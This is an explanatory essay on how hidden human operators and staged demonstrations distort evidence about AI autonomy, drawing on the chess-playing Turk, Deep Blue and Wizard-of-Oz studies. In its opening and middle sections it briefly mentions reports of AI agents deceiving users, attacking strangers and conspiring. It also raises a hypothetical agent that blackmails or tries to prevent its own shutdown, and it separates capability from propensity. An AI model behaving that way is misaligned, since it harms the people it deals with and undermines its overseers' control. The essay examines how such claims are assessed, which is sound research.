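# Hidden human labour and staged autonomy in evidence about AI risk

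## How a hidden person distorts evidence about a machine

An autonomy claim is a statement that a machine or program chose and carried out an action without a person directing it. People made such claims long before computers. The Turk, shown to audiences from 1770, was presented as a chess-playing automaton but had a human player inside. Many autonomy claims are now about AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them run code, send messages or post online over many steps. Reports describe agents that deceived users, attacked strangers or conspired on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Readers take these reports as evidence of what AI systems do when people leave them alone, but the reports are good evidence of this only if people did leave them alone.

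A hidden operator is a person who does or steers what the audience believes a machine does by itself. In statistical terms, the operator is a confounder, an unreported cause that could produce the same observation as the cause the report names. This can happen without anyone lying. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on AI deception, describes Clever Hans, a horse that amazed crowds in the early 20th century by stamping out the answers to sums. His trainer was unknowingly cueing him when to respond. In the 1970s, trainers hoped to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. The psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session, played back the videos and found the trainers unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see.

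### Building a machine and running it

All modern AI involves human labour. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026) describes the people who clean the text that a language model learns from, write sample answers for it to imitate, and rank its outputs so that further training favours the better ones. *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (Nemer and Sobral, 2025) argues that this largely invisible work creates an illusion of machine intelligence. *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (Sarkar, 2023) calls for crediting the data labeller as a third party, alongside the toolmaker and the tool user.

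This seems right as an argument about pay and credit. But Rani and Williams also group data labelling with the work of remote staff who assist driverless cars in traffic, and take both as proof that "full" autonomy still depends on people. The two differ as evidence, because only labour that goes on while the system runs can make an autonomy claim false. If every labeller stopped work tonight, the cars would drive tomorrow as they did today, but if the remote staff stopped, a car that needed their help would be stuck.

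Training helps explain why a system behaves as it does. If a developer trained a model on thousands of examples of blackmail, and it later blackmailed someone without being prompted, the claim that it acted autonomously would be true, but the incident would be poor evidence about models trained differently.

The two kinds of labour can be hard to tell apart in practice. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, studied French platform workers and the companies that use them, and sorted the work into preparing data, checking outputs and impersonating the AI. They concede that checking starts to become impersonation when people correct errors in real time. One example is Julie Desk, a French company that sold an assistant for scheduling meetings by email. Its founders answered every request by hand for eight months to learn the patterns, then had them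 coded. After that the software got 80% of the work right and staff corrected the rest, but they still approved every reply before it went out. A correction made before the customer sees the reply is part of that reply, and the same correction is part of building the next version if the company feeds it back to the software a month later.

### Degrees of involvement

Engineers have graded human involvement for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines, through the car industry's levels of driving automation, to a five-level scale for AI agents. The last scale, from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), runs from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch and use an emergency off-switch. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate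 from capability, so a very able agent that must consult its user before each step has little autonomy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly cautions that its own six levels "do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit".

These scales mostly describe what people do during the work. They say little about someone who wrote the agent's instructions last week, or someone who picked one screenshot out of fifty. An agent at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, with a user who can only watch, may still be following a written instruction to the letter. A list made for judging autonomy claims has to include these people too:

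| What the person does | What remains for the machine | What an outsider would need to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the task | Nothing, or only the display | Who produced the output |
| Drives the machine remotely | Sensing, and carrying out commands | The control link and who staffs it |
| Corrects or approves its outputs | A draft of each output | The drafts beside the final versions |
| Prompts each action | Wording and execution | Every message the agent received |
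| Writes its standing instructions | The choice of particular actions and moments | The instruction file and its edit history |
| Designs the test | A choice among the options the design leaves open | The whole set-up, and runs under other set-ups |
| Selects which outputs to show | The whole of each output | All the outputs, dull ones included |

Staged autonomy is behaviour that a person scripts, prompts or arranges and then presents as the system's own. At the top of the table, the claim of autonomy is plainly false. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* describes a comedy special in the style of the late George Carlin. Its makers presented the jokes as the output of a program trained on Carlin's work. After the threat of a lawsuit, one of the makers admitted through a spokesperson that a person had written the jokes.

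Whether a person's involvement undermines a claim about the machine depends on the claim. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), from Google DeepMind, classes one of its results in arithmetic geometry as "essentially autonomous". A person asked the company's agent, Aletheia, to compute certain constants for one family of groups, then for two more, and it returned a correct solution each time. The label is reasonable in mathematics, where people want to know who had the ideas. But if an agent published an insult after a person asked it to, "essentially autonomous" would mislead even if the agent wrote every word, because people would want to know who decided to insult someone.

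Approval is the hardest form of human involvement to assess, because someone who clicks "yes" a hundred times without reading directs very little, while someone who rejects nine drafts in ten shapes most of the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled just under a million tool calls, meaning single actions such as running a command, from customers' use of its models. For 73% of them, a human appeared to be performing, checking or approving some of the steps. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Among users of the company's coding agent, newcomers let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic's own model classified the tool calls, the company cannot see reviews that happen inside its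 customers' systems, and the data are from the winter of 2025–26. Even with these limits, the data don't support assuming by default that a human was involved or that nobody was.

Selection leaves each output intact and distorts the rate. In a study that *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* reports, Aletheia worked through 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and human graders could give a clear verdict on 200 of its candidate solutions. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct under some reading of the question. Only 13 answered the question as its author evidently meant it. Those 13 are real machine work, but a reader who saw only them would never guess a success rate of 6.5%. (The underlying model dates from November 2025 and later ones are much stronger, so the lesson is about selection and not about what AI can do in mathematics.)

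Percentages of credit do not help much either. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a mathematics paper written with an AI system, sets out part by part what the system proposed, what the mathematician repaired and what the mathematician supplied independently. It does not treat an estimate such as "approximately 80%" from the AI as a formal measurement. Percentages have the same problem in incident reports, since even if an agent were credited with 90% of an attack, the human's 10% might be the decision to attack.

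### What this does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the damage. Write *U* for "the agent did this unaided" and *E* for the evidence. Then

$$P(U \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(E \mid U)\,P(U) + P(E \mid \text{not } U)\,P(\text{not } U)}$$

The prior, $P(U)$, is how likely the story was before the evidence came in. With a made-up prior of 10%, 100 out of 1,000 such stories are true. The evidence is a screenshot of the agent's message. Such a screenshot would turn up in 80% of the true stories and 40% of the false ones, since a person can ask an agent for a startling message or simply type one. That makes 80 true stories with a screenshot and 360 false ones, so a story with a screenshot has an 80 in 440 chance of being true, or about 18%.

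A complete, time-stamped log of everything the agent received and did, held by someone with no stake in the story, is harder to fake than a screenshot. If such a log would also turn up in 80% of true cases but in only 2% of false ones, it would accompany 80 true stories and 18 false ones. The chance that a story with this evidence is true then rises to 80 out of 98, or about 82%.

The whole gain came from the second number, how often the same evidence would appear if a person were behind it. Startling content therefore adds little by itself, because a person can type an alarming message about as easily as a bland one. More screenshots may add little too. Three independent ones would raise the 10% to 47%, but if one hidden operator would have produced all three, the figure stays near 18%.

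Incentives make people more likely to credit a machine with work that a person did. Sarkar says technology firms have an incentive to hide human work because doing so gives customers a sense of magic and keeps up investors' illusion that the product will scale. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* points to a less obvious incentive, which is that mathematicians can win publicity by overstating what AI contributed to their own work.

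On the numbers above, the absence of any record would cut the 10% to about 2%. That holds only where a record would normally become public if the story were true, and operators keep logs private for many reasons. The prior can also vary. Someone who starts at 50% ends at 67% after the same weak screenshot, and a higher starting point becomes reasonable for many kinds of action as agents become able to do more alone.

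### Two opposite errors

An observer can mistake a person's work for a machine's, or the reverse. Both mistakes happened in Boston on November 8, 1991, at the first Loebner Prize contest, a simplified version of Alan Turing's test in which judges converse by terminal and try to tell people from programs. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives a referee's account of the contest. Ten judges spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. Five judges took the winning program for a human. Its declared topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsensical replies were still on topic. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast and one of the two people, for a computer (the organiser, Robert Epstein, counted two). At least one of them thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare.

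The contest's design caused some of this. Equipment failures had cut the number of human participants from four to two, the minimum the organisers had announced to the judges. A judge who mistook a human for a computer then had to label a computer as human to reach that minimum. Epstein accepted that the instructions could have forced the second mistake in two cases.

The mistake of crediting a person with a machine's work can also last for years. In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In the second game it passed up a chance to go after pawns and played quiet moves that shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Chess computers of the time usually grabbed material, and *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) recounts the accusation that a grandmaster must have been behind the move. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years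 on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM answered that people had stepped in only between games, to fix bugs, as the rules allowed. Such fixes are part of building a machine rather than running it. But IBM refused a rematch and held back the detailed logs until after it had decommissioned the machine, which added to the suspicion.

Silver found that the leading chess programs of 2015 all chose the disputed move. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked with the IBM team, wrote in the comments below the article that IBM had eventually put the logs online, and he attributed the delay to indifference. Another reader replied that IBM could have altered them first. Schaeffer (2017), in *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*, quotes Kasparov's book, which says that for twenty years his answer to whether Deep Blue had cheated was "I don't know", and that it was now "no".

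### Can do, tends to do, did

The argument over Deep Blue confused the claim that a machine can find the disputed move with the claim that Deep Blue found it that afternoon without human help. Later programs choose the same move, which shows only that the first claim is true. If the logs are genuine, they are evidence about the second.

Reports about AI agents often conflate three claims. Summerfield and colleagues separate capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. A system might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing which commands would do it, while another might readily do something when instructed but never otherwise. An incident report usually adds a third claim, about occurrence, that the system performed the act in this case without direction.

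Capability and tendency need different evidence. One run is enough to show that a system is able to do something dangerous, even with heavy prompting, so a staged demonstration can be good evidence of capability. Showing a tendency takes many runs without instructions to misbehave, a count of the runs where nothing happened, and a comparison with a more ordinary explanation. For example, the chimpanzee Nim once produced a string of 16 signs, nearly all of them requests for an orange. This looks like a long sentence unless it is compared with the more ordinary explanation that Nim kept signing more or less at random until the food came.

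Establishing what an agent did without human help in an incident requires a record of that particular run, which earlier testing cannot replace. Feng and colleagues propose a test that first gives an agent a task with no help, then adds help in stages until the agent reaches a set rate of success. This would measure how much help the agent needs, but not how much a person gave it during an incident, since people also steer agents that could have managed alone.

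## The chess-playing Turk, 1770 to 1854

The Turk was a life-sized figure in Ottoman dress that sat behind a wooden chest with a chessboard on top. Whenever it played, a person inside the chest chose the moves and worked the arm. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official with a gift for engineering, built it. In 1769 he told the Empress Maria Theresa that he could outdo a visiting French performer's magnetic tricks, and in 1770 he showed the Turk at her court in Vienna. He toured Europe with it in the 1780s. After he died in 1804, his son sold it to Johann Maelzel, a musician and maker of automata, who took it around Europe and, from 1826, the United States. A fire in Philadelphia destroyed it in 1854.

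Kempelen was fairly candid that the Turk was an illusion. According to *The Chess Automaton*, by the English chess writer George Walker, he called the machine a "trifle" and said that its effects came from a bold idea and a fortunate choice of means for the illusion. Many spectators still left believing that clockwork could play chess.

### How the cabinet hid a player

The fullest description of the machine, Silas Weir Mitchell's *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* (1857), appeared three years after the fire. It drew on the memories of his father, the last private owner, whose club had restored the machine in 1840. The Mitchells knew the parts well but were less reliable about how the machine was exhibited. In 1859 George Allen, a Philadelphia professor who had known Maelzel, corrected their account of the order in which the doors were opened. Allen's order is probably right, because it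 agrees with the one recorded from Maelzel's London shows in Robert Willis's *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player* (1821). *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton* (Evans, 1939) prints Mitchell's and Allen's accounts together.

The chest was three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high. It had a small compartment with clockwork filling only the front, a larger one that was nearly empty, and a long drawer beneath both. The drawer stopped well short of the back of the chest, though a sliding rear panel made it look full-depth when open. A trough more than a foot wide ran behind the drawer, with iron rails and a low seat on greased runners. The player sat on this seat with his legs stretched out behind the drawer and could slide from one compartment to the other without getting up.

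| What the exhibitor did | What the audience saw | Where the player was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened the small compartment and held a candle behind it | Clockwork, with light glimmering through | In the large compartment, behind closed doors |
| Locked the small back door, came around to the front and pulled out the drawer | Chessmen and a cushion | Sliding across to sit behind the clockwork |
| Opened the large compartment, front and back, and lit it | A few pieces of brass in an open space | Behind the clockwork |
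| Turned the chest around and lifted the figure's robes | More machinery in the body | Still behind the clockwork and the locked door |
| Shut everything, fiddled at the back and wound a key | A machine about to start | Folding the partitions away to make one room |

The hidden player could not see the board above him. The opponent's chessmen contained magnets, and under each of the 64 numbered squares hung a small iron disc on a balanced lever. A magnetised piece held its disc up against the board. When the opponent lifted the piece, the disc dropped and swung for some seconds, and when the piece landed on another square, the disc under that square rose. The discs did not show which piece had moved, but the player knew the starting position and copied every move onto his own pegged board. The Turk's pieces had no magnets, so even when the opponent captured one, the player saw only one disc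 fall and another rise.

The hidden player replied using a pantograph, a jointed linkage that reproduces at one end a movement made at the other. When he put its steel point into a hole on his own board, the Turk's left hand moved over the matching square above, and a twist opened or closed the fingers. He also started some noisy wheels to suggest clockwork. William Kummer, who had operated the restored machine for Mitchell's father, explained in 1859 that the player worked by the light of a candle, with tubes leading from it up to the figure's turban for ventilation, and that candelabra in the room disguised the smoke.

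To avoid defeats, Maelzel also often offered only endgames. They came from a small book of seventeen positions that the side moving first could win, and the Turk always moved first.

### Why inspection convinced people

Karl Gottlieb von Windisch, whose 1783 account Walker quotes at length, first guessed from the size of the chest that it hid a child of ten or twelve, and other visitors said the same aloud. The guess was nearly right, but when Kempelen opened the doors, Windisch searched the darkest corners, found no room for anything as big as his hat, and gave up his theory.

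He told his readers that every door stood open at the same time. Willis compared this with a drawing that Kempelen had supplied, and found that the back doors of the chest were shut while it was turned around. When the inspection ended, nearly half of the interior was still out of sight. Spectators had seen each part of the chest empty at some moment and concluded that the whole chest had been empty at once, but a man on a sliding seat could have stayed hidden by moving out of each part before it was shown.

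Because the exhibitor always opened the doors in the same order, the inspection would have looked much the same whether or not anyone was inside, so it should not have changed anyone's opinion much. Willis treated the fixed order as a clue, since an exhibitor who only wanted to show idle clockwork could have opened the doors in any order and would sometimes have varied it over the years. Willis also asked why the exhibitor displayed the machinery so freely at rest but never in motion.

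Wrong guesses about how the Turk worked helped its exhibitors. Kempelen kept peering into a small casket during games, which drew suspicion away from the chest. When New Yorkers decided in 1826 that Maelzel was pressing hidden springs, he stood twenty feet away while the figure played. Some of them kept track of his household instead and noticed that a Frenchwoman, who was the hidden player, was always absent for the first hour of a show. Maelzel then told a newspaper editor's son the secret, put him in the chest and had the woman play against the machine in public.

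Maelzel's other machines made it easier to believe that the Turk played by itself. He exhibited it beside a mechanical trumpeter and a set of rope-dancing figures, although by Allen's account a man guided the rope-dancers' motions. Evans quotes the May 1827 diary of Robert Gilmor, a Baltimore merchant, who wrote that hiding a man in the chest would be a "contemptible trick" and that the beauty of the other automata ruled it out, though he later changed his mind.

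### Attempts at exposure

In 1784 Philip Thicknesse anonymously published a 20-page pamphlet in London, *The speaking figure and the automaton chess-player, exposed and detected*, in which he argued that a small child worked the machine. He was right that a person was hidden inside, but a child small enough to fit easily would also have had to beat competent adults regularly, and he did not explain how anyone could stay hidden while the doors were open.

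The theory that a child operated the Turk lasted a long time. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Automaton*, an early entry, withdrew the "full credit" that the work had once given to the mechanical chess player and attributed its play to a thin, well-taught boy under the board. Its informant got the story from Joseph Friedrich von Racknitz in Dresden. The entry's writer had investigated another machine with a much better method. Two showmen in Scotland were exhibiting a figure that wrote words, and he noticed that it never wrote when both men were in view. He insisted on seeing them together until one admitted that his partner worked it from behind a screen.

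Racknitz had built his own chess machine and published its design in 1789. He was right that Kempelen's machine used magnets, though he put magnetised needles under the squares where Kempelen had iron discs. His hiding place was wrong, because his player lay flat behind the drawer, which only a very small person could do. His replica proved that a hidden person could run such a machine, but not that Kempelen's worked the same way. Racknitz's plates also misled the Mitchells. According to Allen, the elder Mitchell could not read German and took them for pictures of the original, which is why the 1857 account says that Kempelen's machine probably had no sliding seat and needed a small operator.

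Willis showed with a scale drawing how a full-grown man could fit inside. (Maelzel's last regular player, William Schlumberger, was over six feet tall by Mitchell's account.) Willis's best argument was about the key. A real spring or weight has to be wound in proportion to the work it does, but the Turk sometimes made 63 moves on one winding, while at other times the exhibitor wound it after seven moves or three, and once after none. The key also seemed to make the same number of turns every time, so it was driving nothing, except perhaps a ratchet for the sound. This argument is sound whatever one believes about the limits of machines. But Willis wrongly placed the player upright inside the figure, with his arm in its arm, watching the board through its waistcoat.

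The most direct evidence of a hidden operator had the least effect. On a very hot day in the last week of May 1827, two boys in Baltimore climbed onto a shed roof overlooking the space behind Maelzel's curtain. After the chess, they saw Maelzel open the shutters and lift the top off the chest, and Schlumberger climb out in his shirt-sleeves. The *Baltimore Gazette* printed the story on June 1. Maelzel denied it, and a leading Washington newspaper suggested that he had planted it as publicity. According to Allen, the public could not believe that two boys had solved a puzzle that had defeated mathematicians and monarchs.

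A former operator of the Turk confessed in 1834. The Cornhill Magazine's *The Automaton Chess-Player* (1885) says that the operator, Mouret, sold the secret and that a French magazine used it to publish a full description of the mechanism. In 1836 an American writer still treated the matter as open.

### Poe's true conclusion and false premise

Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and in April 1836 the Southern Literary Messenger published his essay arguing that a man was inside. He was right, though his reasons varied widely in quality.

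Poe's most famous argument that the Turk hid a human was that it sometimes lost. He wrote that a pure machine "would always win", reasoning that the principle that let a machine play a game could be extended to let it win one, and then to let it win them all. But following the rules, playing well and playing perfectly differ vastly in difficulty, and a machine can do the first without coming near the third. Deep Blue lost the opening game of the match in which it beat Kasparov, so Poe's rule would have wrongly implied that it hid a human too.

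He also took the irregular timing of the Turk's moves as evidence of a human player, since clockwork could easily have been regular. This argument is weak for a similar reason, because a machine may take longer over some positions than others. His point about gestures is better. The Turk rolled its eyes and shook its head when the next move was obvious and kept still when the position was hard. A designer imitating thought would have done the opposite, but a person hidden inside would have been too busy with a hard position to move the eyes and head.

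One of Poe's arguments was an experiment. By then the opponent sat at a separate table, and Maelzel walked back and forth copying moves between the two boards. Poe said that the figure's left shoulder stirred about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent took back a move at that instant, the arm stopped, although Maelzel had his back turned and had changed nothing on the Turk's board. Poe inferred that somebody other than Maelzel was watching the opponent. The design is excellent because it separates the exhibitor from the machine. But the result is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's mechanism, because a player relying on discs under the Turk's board could not have seen what happened at the other table. Perhaps the player heard something, or perhaps the test never worked as neatly as Poe reported.

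His strongest evidence came from Schlumberger's movements rather than the machine's mechanics. Schlumberger travelled everywhere with Maelzel and had no visible job beyond helping to pack and unpack the automaton. People saw him before and after the shows but never during them, and when he fell ill in Richmond the exhibitions stopped. The New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, published that June, singled this out as corroboration. The same check, finding out who is missing while the machine works, caught the showmen in Scotland.

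Poe thought such observations were almost unnecessary, because he believed he could show from first principles that a mind directed the Turk. He argued that Charles Babbage's calculating engine was no counterexample, since each step in arithmetic follows inevitably from the last, while no move in chess determines the next. Willis had started from the same assumption, that responding to a changing game was "the province of intellect alone".

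### Cartwright, Babbage and the legends

Edmund Cartwright, an English clergyman, later recalled a conversation in 1784 with some gentlemen who thought a weaving machine was impracticable. He replied that an automaton had lately been playing chess in London, and that they would surely not call weaving harder than that. He patented his first power loom in 1785. The Turk was a fraud, but Cartwright was right that weaving could be mechanised, since it repeats a fixed cycle of movements and is much easier to mechanise than chess. We have only his recollection, and he may have wanted to build a loom anyway, but he clearly found the Turk useful as proof of what machines could do.

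Babbage played against the Turk in London during Maelzel's visit of 1819–20 and lost. He traced the origin of his calculating engines to the errors in printed mathematical tables rather than to that defeat. In his memoirs of 1864 he argued, contrary to Poe, that a machine could in principle play any game of skill.

Many of the best-known stories about the Turk are false or doubtful. Mitchell wrote that Napoleon placed a magnet on the board, wrapped the figure in a lady's shawl and swept the pieces away in disgust. Allen dismissed all of this as apocryphal. In the more plausible version, Napoleon played at Schönbrunn Palace in 1809, tried the same illegal move three times, and laughed when the Turk cleared the board. No good evidence supports the story that Frederick the Great lost to the machine and bought its secret, though Evans repeats the defeat as fact. Evans rejects the most elaborate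 legend, in which Kempelen built the Turk to smuggle a legless Polish officer out of Russia and Catherine the Great played against it. The French conjuror Robert-Houdin told that story in his memoirs, and a later edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* presented it as fact, although there is no evidence that the Turk ever went to Russia.

### A player in another room, and a machine that played

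Imitators continued to hide people inside their machines. In 1882 the police in Bordeaux closed one such exhibit because the work was ruining the health of the eighteen-year-old inside. Charles Gumpel, a London maker of artificial limbs, had already built a figure that didn't need an operator inside. Called Mephisto, it went on show in 1878 at an open-sided table, so visitors could see that nobody was hiding in it. The chess master Isidor Gunsberg sat in a different room and directed the figure through electrical and magnetic devices, as *Mephisto the Magnificent* explains.

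Gunsberg operated Mephisto from outside the room, so people who had learned from the Turk to look for a man in the chest were looking in the wrong place. A more thorough inspection of the machine would not have uncovered him unless someone followed the connections out of the room. Mephisto entered a London tournament in 1878, and writers at the time credited it as the first automaton to win a formal chess event.

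In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that did play chess. It played only one kind of ending, a white king and rook against a black king moved by a person. Electromagnets moved the white pieces according to fixed rules, and the machine forced checkmate every time. It also detected illegal moves. A machine does not have to predict its opponent's next move, which Poe was right to say nobody can do. It needs only a rule that gives a reply to each possible position, just as a calculator needs a rule for whatever numbers someone enters.

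Exposing the Turk showed only that a person had chosen its moves, and left open whether a machine could play chess. Evans, who knew the whole history of the fraud, wrote in 1939 that no machine could possibly imitate the human mind at chess, although Torres Quevedo's machine had by then been winning one chess endgame for 27 years.

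## Wizard-of-Oz experiments, in which a person plays the machine

A Wizard-of-Oz study is an accepted research method in which participants believe they are using a machine that a person is secretly operating or simulating. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, in which the wizard turns out to be a man behind a screen, and researchers call the hidden person the wizard. The method lets them learn how people would use a machine before anyone has built it.

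The computer versions go back to the 1970s. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014), a history of the method, mentions a self-service airline ticket machine from 1971 that needed a human operator to deal with the booking system. In 1975, Malhotra let people type business questions in ordinary English to a "perfect" information system, and composed the answers himself with the help of a database. Few participants realised this until he told them, and many had been extremely impressed by what the system could do.

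Pettersson and Wik distinguish implemented automaticity, which is how much a machine does by itself, from perceived automaticity, which is how much it seems to do by itself. Malhotra's system, like the Turk, did very little by itself but seemed to do a great deal. But Malhotra knew which parts were his own work, and he published that fact.

### The listening typewriter

In the early 1980s computers could not reliably turn speech into text. Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz, researchers at IBM, wanted to know whether an imperfect machine would still be worth having. In *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter* (1983), they asked people to dictate letters into a microphone. A typist in the next room typed what they said, and the text appeared on the participant's screen. If a word was not in a fixed dictionary, the system showed a row of Xs. By changing the dictionary, the experimenters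 could imitate a machine that knew 1,000 words, 5,000 words or any word. They also compared dictating with pauses between words and dictating in continuous speech.

Some versions seemed at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users. Gould and colleagues concluded that a machine with a large vocabulary might be useful even if the speaker had to pause between words. This mattered because separate words are much easier for a computer to recognise than continuous speech.

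The study is evidence about how people would respond to a machine with an assumed level of ability, but not that a computer could recognise 5,000 words, since the typist recognised them. The simulated machine also marked its failures with a row of Xs, which is easy to spot. Real speech software often inserts a plausible wrong word instead, so users might have liked a real machine with the same vocabulary less.

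The typist's speed was also a limit. Few people can type as fast as others talk, so a slow typist can make the imagined machine look slow. *Listening typewriter simulation studies* partly repeated the work, using a machine shorthand system instead of the ordinary keyboard.

### Taking the wizard out

J. F. Kelley, who named the method, used it to build CAL, a program that let people manage their appointments by typing ordinary English. Kelley (1984) describes the process in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications*. He first interviewed 23 business professionals about their calendars and wrote the functions that would store and change appointments. Then he ran sessions without any language software and played that part of the system himself. He used what people typed in those sessions to build a simple first version, and later removed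 himself from the system.

Fifteen participants then used this version one at a time. Kelley sat in another room with a screen that copied theirs, and stepped in whenever the program made a mistake. After each session he extended the program and re-ran difficult sentences from earlier sessions to check that he had not broken anything. The first participant used 55 different words, and the second used 40, 22 of them new. New words were rare after about ten sessions, and by the fifteenth Kelley hardly had to intervene.

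He then stopped changing the program and let it run without human help while six new people stored 87 appointments. CAL got three of them wrong without anyone noticing, all because one participant typed times without a colon. That is a 97% success rate. The rate falls to 86% if failures also include mistakes that a user caught, entries that the program abandoned, and five cases that it resolved by asking a question.

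Only these last six sessions measure what CAL could do, because in the first fifteen Kelley could step in when it failed. The sample is small and covers only calendars, but it is the right kind of evidence. Few autonomy claims in this field come with a comparable test, in which the developer freezes the system, removes the helper and tries it on people who had no part in building it.

The participants could not have supplied this evidence themselves. Kelley had told them that he would be next door watching the printout, but not that he might be writing some of it. The "computer" occasionally made spelling mistakes when he was typing, but nobody seriously doubted that a computer was acting alone. Kelley remarked that it seemed to take active effort to convince people that the program was less capable than it appeared.

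### When a simulation is sound

Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg (1993) argue in *Wizard of Oz Studies* that people adapt their language to whoever they think is listening, as they do with children and foreigners. Conversations between people are therefore a poor guide to how someone will address a computer. Conversations with an existing program mostly show how people cope with that program's limits. A simulation avoids both problems, but only if participants believe they are talking to a computer.

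It is hard for a person to pass as a machine, because people type slowly, misspell words and answer the same question differently on different days. The Swedish team built software that gave the wizard about 40 pages of ready-made text in menus, a button that instantly sent the message "Wait", and a time-stamped log. For some applications, the team ran 20 to 40 pilot sessions before they were satisfied.

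They also found that putting an unfinished real program behind the wizard only exposes the program's gaps, and they gave up on a system for tax advice for this reason. Participants need a task with several acceptable outcomes, because detailed instructions lead them to type the experimenter's phrases back. Systems that give advice were especially hard to imitate, because the wizard struggled to give consistent answers even to the same person.

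In interviews after a series of 60 dialogues, two people said they had been suspicious. Participants in half of the dialogues knew from the start that they were dealing with a person, so the fairer figure is two in 30 rather than two in 60. That is still low, but it may not hold for other groups. Pettersson and Wik cite a study whose participants, all computer science students, were very suspicious of the system.

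Dahlbäck and colleagues also asked their participants what would be hardest for a computer to handle. Most named spelling correction and large vocabularies. Nobody mentioned pronouns or keeping track of a conversation, although many of their own sentences made sense only in the context of the earlier conversation. The "machine" had handled those sentences, which was very hard for computers in 1993, and the participants had not found this odd.

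Whether the deception is necessary depends on what the researchers want to measure. In another 1993 experiment, by Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander, participants knew that a person was playing a software assistant called Turvy. They still spoke more curtly to Turvy than to the experimenter beside them, and referred to Turvy and the person playing it as separate beings. Dahlbäck and colleagues were studying habits such as pronoun use, which they doubted anyone could act out on request. Both views seem reasonable, since people can deliberately adopt a curt tone but probably not a natural pattern of pronouns.

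A more serious objection is that the results depend on the wizard's idea of a computer. Pettersson and Wik quote a reviewer, de Vicente, who made this point about a 1997 book comparing conversations between people with conversations between people and simulated computers. De Vicente argued that if a computer could talk just like a person, none of the differences in the book would appear. Such studies are still useful, but each finding depends on the kind of machine the wizard portrayed. Findings about how people address a stiff, literal computer may not apply to a modern language model that chats fluently.

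In 1975 a well-informed participant could have worked out that no computer could give Malhotra's answers. A language model could now write them, so a fluent answer is little help in telling whether a person or a program is replying.

### What papers on robots left out

Researchers who study how people interact with robots took up the method widely, because a robot that can hold a conversation is expensive to build and easy to fake. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 such experiments published between 2001 and 2011. Wizards handled the robot's speech or understanding of speech in 72% of the experiments, and gestures and other non-verbal behaviour in 48%.

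In 91% of the experiments the researchers limited what the wizard could make the robot do or say, but they limited what the wizard could recognise in only 11%. The second figure is more worrying. A robot with ten stock phrases seems limited, but a person choosing the phrase hears every word and may catch hesitation, sarcasm or a puzzled face. A real robot with the same ten phrases would choose badly far more often. In a 2002 project on language training, Pettersson dealt with this problem by forbidding the wizard to look into the test room or hear anything from it. The wizard received only the participant's mouse movements, as a program would have.

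Only two of the 54 experiments (3.7%) reported measuring the wizard's errors, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. Some of the other teams may have done these things without reporting them, but readers can't tell whether a robot's odd reply was part of the design or the wizard's mistake. About 24% reported using the method in repeated rounds of design, as Kelley had.

Riek proposed a list of questions for researchers to answer in their papers: which parts of the robot were autonomous and which the wizard controlled, how many wizards took part, who they were, what training they had, how the researchers dealt with the wizards' mistakes, including deliberate ones, and whether the wizard knew the hypothesis. A wizard who knows the expected result may unintentionally steer towards it, as Clever Hans's trainer did.

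Papers on these experiments should also report any delays in the machine's replies, because every reply has to pass through a person. Pettersson and Wik describe a 2008 experiment in which children drummed or struck poses for a robot to copy. When the robot responded late, the children tended to keep going for longer, at least in some conditions. If a paper on a similar experiment left out the delay, readers would mistake the effect of the delay for a fact about how children behave with robots.

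Journals limit the space for these details, so Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues propose putting them in an appendix with a standard format (*Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2023).

Someone other than the wizard may also help keep up the illusion. Horizon CDT's *Performing the Wizards of Oz* (2020), a British doctoral training centre's account of one such study, notes that the researcher in the room with the participant has to credit the wizard's actions to the robot and cover for glitches. Maelzel did much the same when he wound a key that drove nothing. A log of the wizard's commands would not record what the researcher did to maintain the illusion.

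The method is still in use. Manavi and colleagues (2025), in *Wizard of Oz*, report on Pepper, a humanoid robot they have used in care homes since 2017. Their operator either simulates some of its functions or steps in when the system is running but people do not fully trust it. The workshop paper *Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed* notes that a company with no customer data could train an early AI model on a wizard's choices.

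### Debriefing

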